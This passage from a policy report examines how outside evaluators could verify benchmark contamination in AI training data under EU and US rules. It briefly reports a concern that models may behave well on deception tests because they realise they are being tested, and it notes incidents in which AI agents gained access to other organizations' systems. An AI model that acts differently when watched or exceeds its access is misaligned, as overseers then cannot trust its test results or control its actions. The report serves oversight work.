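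An evaluator worried about a particular benchmark has an advantage over the verifier in that experiment, because they know which text to test. They could measure the model's error on the test questions at every checkpoint and look for a sudden drop. They would also need similar questions the model had never seen, to check whether it had just become better at that kind of problem. Choi and colleagues list checking for a particular item as a possible use of a transcript, but their experiments on secretly added data don't test this.

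The protocol has other gaps:

- It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know all the data in advance. The developer could still hash a fixed list of problems, such as the one that contained Olmo 3's copies of ZebraLogic, but the other checks wouldn't apply.
- A developer might hide a change by training at a lower learning rate than it reported, or by making small edits directly to the weights.
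- The developer has to choose the seed in this way before training, so the full protocol can't check models that already exist.
- The verifier needs hardware that can reproduce parts of the training run, which few organizations have for a frontier model.

Choi and colleagues tested models with up to 1 billion parameters and present the protocol as a starting point, without a mathematical proof that it is secure. The temporary memorization was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but weaker near the end of training, when exposure to test questions probably matters most.

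Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer had disclosed the right data, so the evaluator would still have to search that data for test questions.

### Commitments and secure hardware

Under this protocol, the verifier sees the data and the weights, which developers are unlikely to accept. A cryptographic commitment can reduce how much they reveal. At the time of training, the developer gives the verifier a hash of the dataset and keeps the data itself. If it later provides different data for inspection, the hash won't match. The developer can also hash each document separately and arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets it reveal one document and prove that it belongs to the dataset without showing the others.

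A commitment prevents the developer from swapping datasets later, but doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on the dataset it committed to. To prove that, the verifier still needs something like the checks on the training transcript. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests running these checks on computers that both sides trust. The verifier would hold only hashes, and the developer would load the matching data and weights for the test. The computers would have no outside connection and no permanent storage, so they could not leak or keep the developer's data.

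*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes a similar check for a public data trust, an organization that would let developers use its data on certain conditions. The trust would examine a developer's checkpoints to make sure that the developer had not also trained on other data. The developer could send the checkpoints encrypted, but the verifier would have to decrypt them to run the check, so the proposal relies partly on third parties with a legal duty of secrecy.

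Secure hardware could reduce the need for such trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting even the computer's owner see or change the program or its data. It can produce a signed statement of which program it ran. In a trial like EleutherAI's, an enclave could confirm that it had run the agreed search on data with the agreed hash. That would address OpenMined's concern about which data the host had used, but it would not show whether the model had been trained on that data. Both sides would also have to trust the chip's maker.

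### Objections to data access and proposed safeguards

OpenMined lists competition, trust and safety, security, privacy and legal concerns as developers' reasons for refusing access. In the copyright cases, publishers are using evidence about OpenAI's data to sue it, so a developer might reasonably worry that an evaluator's findings would also end up in court.

Such objections are weaker when the developer releases only overlap figures. But even a narrow search requires somebody to run code on sensitive data, so security risks remain.

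The most detailed recent attempt to assess those risks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and consultation with 39 experts, including people from frontier developers and independent evaluators. Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how much access outsiders get. The participants included Kevin Klyman, who co-wrote the paper that calls on developers to report train-test overlap.

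The May 2026 report rates the risks of giving outside evaluators access to training data:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| Somebody learns enough to build a similar model | High |
| Sensitive data leaks by accident | High |
| An attacker learns how to plant harmful training data | Medium |
| Somebody uses knowledge of the data in other attacks | Medium |
| An attacker steals login details for the data | Medium |
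| Somebody learns how to get around the model's safeguards | Low |

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings, which rest partly on expert judgment, as indicative. The first rating also seems too high for a benchmark search. They justify it by calling the developer's methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques a "blueprint" for the model, but an evaluator doesn't need to see them to count matching questions. The risk of an accidental leak is harder to dismiss, because an error in a search program could release private text along with the results.

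They recommend technical, procedural and contractual safeguards. Evaluators could work in secure enclaves or environments that block data exports. Developers could vet evaluators, log their sessions, limit them to the data they need and set their logins to expire automatically. Contracts could require evaluators to destroy any data they hold and report security incidents. The inspections of OpenAI's data used some of the same measures, such as identity checks and a ban on copying.

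Most of these safeguards wouldn't make an overlap search less accurate, but two could interfere with it. One is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can tell whether a particular document is in the data. If the noise typically changes a count by about five, an evaluator could still see that roughly 100 of 500 questions had matches, but couldn't tell whether any particular question did. They therefore couldn't compare the model's accuracy on exposed and unexposed questions.

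A developer can review an evaluator's queries for signs that the evaluator is trying to extract the data. This helps prevent attacks that rebuild a document from repeated searches, but it also shows the developer which test questions the evaluator is looking for. For a held-out test, the evaluator could have a third party review the queries or run them inside an enclave that hides them from the developer.

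## The access that laws and audit proposals provide

An evaluator who accepts all of these safeguards still needs the developer's permission, unless a law requires the developer to give access. The European Union has the strongest law of this kind. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and appoint outside experts to test it. Those experts would also need to search the training data to measure exposure directly, but it isn't clear that the Commission can demand that.

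### When the Commission can evaluate a model

The AI Office can evaluate a model for either of two reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, an online copy of that part of the AI Act:

- It wants to check whether the developer is meeting its obligations, and the information it has already requested is not enough.
- It wants to investigate systemic risks (large-scale harm from the most capable models), particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel.

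An inflated score on a public leaderboard probably wouldn't qualify. But developers of the most capable models have to evaluate them for systemic risk, and exposure to test questions during training can distort these evaluations too. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 98% of the dangerous requests in a public safety test. If the post-training data included those requests along with suitable refusals, the model might refuse new requests much less often. On a test of dangerous knowledge, exposure would instead make the model look more dangerous than it is.

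For either purpose, the Commission can request access to the model through APIs or other technical means, "including source code". It can fine a developer that refuses.

### What the July 2026 regulation adds

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August 10, gives a longer list of the access that the Commission may request. Much of it would help an evaluator who suspects memorization:

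| Access named in the regulation | Possible use |
|---|---|
| APIs | Recall probes and comparisons with new questions |
| Model weights | Tests based on token probabilities, and further training |
| Inspecting and changing the system's state | Reading activations while the model answers |
| Source code | Finding the rules for filtering out test questions, if the code for preparing data is included |
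| Hosting infrastructure | Checking whether the developer keeps copies of the questions |
| Internal access, up to what employees have | Using the developer's own tools for searching its data |

The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would record the evaluation. This helps keep held-out tests private, since an ordinary API exposes them to the developer. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, Uuk (2026) supported this power because a developer that could watch the tests might change how its model behaves.

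Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use these powers. A university researcher who doubts a benchmark score can't use them, but could apply to become one of those experts. The Commission has to consider an expert's ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months, and experts must declare their interests. Uuk had criticized the draft for not requiring such declarations.

Uuk also asked the Commission to publish a summary of its findings after each evaluation, but the final regulation doesn't require one. Even if the Commission found that a model had trained on a widely used benchmark, other evaluators might never hear about it.

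### Whether the Commission can demand training data

The regulation doesn't mention training data, but there are good arguments that it could cover it, because its list of possible access is open-ended and includes "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". At least some employees can search the data, as Anthropic did when it looked for the answers to CharXiv questions in its pretraining data, so the Commission could ask for the same ability. This argument would be weaker against a developer whose staff have no good search tools, as OpenAI said of itself in court in 2024.

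The regulation also requires developers to give access to "all the elements" of the model needed for the evaluation. An evaluator checking whether the model had seen a safety test could argue that this includes the training data. Developers can't impose constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and withholding the training data would impede this check.

The main argument against reading Article 92 of the AI Act to include training data is that the Act mentions such data explicitly elsewhere. Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Article 92 covers access to "the general-purpose AI model" and doesn't mention datasets. A developer could argue that the data was used to make the model but isn't part of it. The July regulation can't settle this by itself, because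 an implementing regulation can't give the Commission more power than the Act does.

The comparison with Article 74 would make it hard for the Commission to justify demanding a copy of the whole training corpus. It would have a better case if it asked only for a search of the corpus for the questions in a particular safety test, run on the developer's own computers. That would be closer to the access employees have and would reveal much less private text.

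The Commission could avoid the dispute by using Article 91, which lets it request documents and other information. It could ask for the overlap between the training data and a named test, the matching rule, and a list of the flagged questions. The developer would still run the search and report the result itself. But the Commission can fine developers for supplying incorrect or misleading information, which makes such a report more trustworthy than a voluntary one.

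### How the Commission has used its powers

So far the Commission seems to have relied on requests for information. Some of the August requests that Mätzler describes included extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the two companies' agents gained access to other organizations' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests had covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny, citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

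No Article 92 evaluation had become public by early December. An inadequate answer to a request for information can be grounds for one, so the current requests could lead to the first evaluation. But those requests arose from security incidents, and nothing Virkkunen mentioned suggests that the Commission has asked about benchmark overlap.

### What the Code of Practice asks for

Developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary, so developers can also show compliance in other ways.

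Developers that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless the developer has already shown that the model is about as safe as another one or can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarizes the access that these evaluators should get, which can include the model's activations and reasoning traces, its logits (the raw scores behind the token probabilities), and the versions with the fewest safety measures. With logits for the whole vocabulary, an evaluator could run even Min-K%++, which most commercial APIs don't allow.

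The Code provides for more access to data than the Commission's regulation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, read one of its appendices as requiring developers to give evaluation teams training data, test sets and past results, where appropriate for the risk and the method of evaluation. An evaluator with the training data and test sets could estimate *a*, the share of exposed questions, for the developer's own safety tests.

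However, how much access evaluators get depends on how "where appropriate" is interpreted. An evaluator could reasonably argue that a score on a public virology test means little unless somebody has checked the training data for its questions. The developer could answer that the evaluator should write new questions instead. Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any frontier company had given evaluators more than general information about its training data, such as which topics the data included or left out.

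The Code also treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For a search by meaning, computing embeddings for Olmo 3's pretraining data would take roughly 57 processors for four weeks or 230 for one week, based on the earlier estimate of 1,600 processor-days. These figures assume the evaluator can start immediately, which the publishers who inspected OpenAI's data could not do.

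When discussing the quality of evaluations, Charnock and colleagues emphasize the Code's requirements to get a model to show its full abilities and to test whether people can get around its safeguards. Those requirements reduce the risk of underestimating a dangerous model, but they wouldn't reveal that a model had passed a safety test because it had trained on that test.

Industry commenters objected to a draft of the Code that would give evaluators "non-restrictive" access, engineering support and computing budgets on request, which they said went far beyond current practice. They wanted the Code to recognize other kinds of outside scrutiny after a model's release, such as independent research and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws).

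These alternatives can find new flaws in a model, but a bug bounty doesn't let anyone search private training data. The objection to unrestricted access also applies less to a search for a fixed list of test questions, because the evaluator needs neither the weights nor a copy of the training text.

### Whether access to the model's answers is enough

Two papers from 2024 seem to disagree about how much access an auditor needs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss important problems. They want auditors to also have white-box access and what they call "outside-the-box" access to information such as the developer's methods, documentation and data.

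Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access. They think it is easier to standardize and strikes a good balance between what an auditor can learn and concerns about trade secrets, privacy and cost. They suggest deciding whether an auditor needs more access by treating the audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts from a default assumption and looks for enough evidence to reject it.

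The two positions are compatible, because a minimum can also be insufficient. Which matters more for memorization depends on what evaluators assume by default. Black-box access is sometimes enough if they assume that a model has not seen a test and look for proof that it has. For example, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a Django fix when given only its ID. But black-box access is not enough if they assume that the model has seen the test until the developer shows otherwise, because a model that fails every recall probe may still have trained on the questions.

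The second assumption seems more sensible for an old public benchmark with copies all over the web. The first is fairer to the developer when the test is new and has good security.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues tried to make the Code's idea of "appropriate" access more concrete. They divide access into three levels, called AL1 to AL3, and match them to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Each level includes everything in the one before:

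| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text answers, reasoning traces, copies saved during training, versions without safety training | Topics and sources left out, dual-use topics included, subjects covered in fine-tuning |
| AL2 | Token probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks words | Same as AL1 |
| AL3 | All activations, gradients and logits, and more flexible fine-tuning | Detailed breakdown of the datasets, and how the developer chose and filtered them |

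AL2 would help an evaluator studying memorization a lot, even though it adds no information about the data. With token probabilities from copies of the model saved during training, the evaluator could look for a sudden drop in the model's error on the test questions, as they could with the training transcripts that Choi and colleagues propose. But Charnock and colleagues mention only the probabilities of output tokens, which aren't enough for most membership tests.

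With fine-tuning access, the evaluator could train several models on the same task data before comparing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today.

To count exposed questions, though, the evaluator has to search the data. Charnock and colleagues include "controlled querying of datasets" in their list of information that developers could share, but only at AL3, the most complete level of disclosure. Their summary of AL3 omits it and mentions only the breakdown of the datasets and the developer's account of how it prepared them, so an evaluator could receive everything in the summary and still be unable to search the data for questions.

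### Data about dangerous content

Charnock and colleagues list 11 kinds of information about training data that a developer might share. Four concern dual-use content, meaning material with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as research on pathogens. These four include all three items at the middle level of disclosure: how much dual-use data there is, how much got past the filters, and how common it is in each language and medium. None of the 11 mentions benchmarks or overlap with a test.

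This fits their purpose, which is to help evaluators predict what dangerous things a model might have learned. But such figures, like those in a data manifest, don't show whether the data contains a particular test question.

A developer that has classified its documents by topic could search only the virology documents for the questions in a virology test, which would take far less computation than searching everything. The search would miss questions in mislabeled documents, such as a long file of mixed exam papers, but it would still be a reasonable first step for an evaluator with only a week.

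Charnock and colleagues also write that internal evaluation reports could help distinguish good behavior from memorization. They cite Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that raised this kind of concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. A model might behave well in a test because it recognizes the scenario from training or realizes it is being tested. Evaluators could start by comparing the scenarios in the reports with the post-training data, if the developer let them see both.

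### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, approach access from the other end, by asking how confident an audit allows people to be. Many of the co-authors work for organizations that evaluate or audit AI systems, and so could benefit from more audits. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
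| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Direct evidence gathered over months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Full information about all company activities, with monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Checks that would work even if the company tried hard to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1), which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible.

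Their example of a conclusion at AAL-2 is that the auditor "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations". Reproducing the evaluations would catch a company that had invented a score or reported only its best runs, but it would not reveal that memorization had inflated the score. If a model scores 75% partly because it has memorized some of the questions, it will score about 75% for the auditor too.

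An AAL-2 audit could still cover test exposure if the auditor included it in the plan. Auditors at this level check most or all of the company's safety case, its structured argument that a system is safe enough. If that argument depends on a test score, they should check whether the model had seen the test. AAL-2 conclusions have to rest on direct evidence, so an auditor should repeat at least part of the search before accepting the company's own overlap figure.

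Cost is not much of an obstacle. By the earlier estimate, computing embeddings for Olmo 3's pretraining data would cost about $100,000, at most a tenth of the price of an AAL-2 audit. A frontier company's data would probably cost more to process, and judging the matches would be an additional expense.

Higher levels don't automatically help either. Compute accounting, one of the main tools at AAL-3, tracks how a company uses its processors and can reveal a hidden training run. It cannot reveal a benchmark hidden in the training data, because even 144 copies of a 27,000-token test make up less than a millionth of a 10-trillion-token training run. To find the benchmark, an AAL-3 auditor would have to use their full access to the company's information to search the data itself.

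Brundage and colleagues list proprietary training data among the sensitive assets that audits have to protect, and note that privacy law restricts access to some datasets. But they suggest that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. For benchmarks, that could mean marking a score as unverified when the developer won't allow a search of its training data. This would give developers a reason to cooperate, and an auditor could do it without any new legal powers.

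They also recommend test environments where the company can't observe the auditor's tests, partly so that it can't train its models to pass them. This would help keep held-out questions secret, as would the Commission's power to switch off logging.

### The AEF-1 standard

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Its main requirement on access, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends giving evaluators information about the training process and data where relevant to a trustworthy evaluation.

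This wording is vague, but it may suit an evaluator of memorization better than a fixed list would. If the characteristic under evaluation is the model's exposure to a test, API access isn't sufficient, and the evaluator has a basis for asking to search the training data. If it is hacking ability, the developer can more easily argue that the training data is irrelevant. It would therefore help evaluators to name exposure as one of the things they are testing when they negotiate the contract.

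A standard like this is useful only if evaluators can refuse an evaluation that falls short of it. Those who depend on a developer's goodwill for future access may accept less than the standard recommends. Uuk notes, for instance, that METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 while warning that it had limited access to information needed to interpret the results.

### The White House accord

In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

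In December, the companies agreed on dates for their commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has promised to do by December 31: form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

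None of these commitments mentions training data or benchmark scores. The auditors' main task is to check whether a company's safety controls work. An auditor could confirm that a company ran all the tests it promised to run but never check whether the model had trained on those tests.

The accord also doesn't define who can be an auditor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she is right about these omissions. She warns that customers may mistake a favorable but narrow report for a general endorsement. This probably applies to benchmark scores, since readers who learn that an auditor has approved a company's testing may assume that somebody has checked the scores for memorization.

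Because the accord leaves the scope open, a company could include an overlap search in its auditor's contract. Three of the six signers, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, have already searched their own data for test questions. An auditor could start by repeating one of those searches and comparing the results, which would need little new software. It is unknown whether any of the contracts will include such a search.

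### Federal testing and state laws

The federal government also tests some models itself. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether government testers can see any training data, or whether they check if a model has already seen a public test before relying on that test.

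If the framework covers only access to models, government testers are in much the same position as other evaluators with an API or the weights, except that they see the model earlier. Early access helps in one way, by letting testers use questions written after the model's training ended, before anyone can train a later version on them.

State laws don't give outside evaluators access to training data either. California's AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary of training data. SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside evaluators. The law as signed doesn't require an audit or entitle those evaluators to see training data. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

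SB 53 may still help a little, because a developer that has to describe its outside evaluators' role could also state whether those evaluators searched the training data for the tests they used. Readers have no reason to assume the evaluators did this if the developer doesn't say so.
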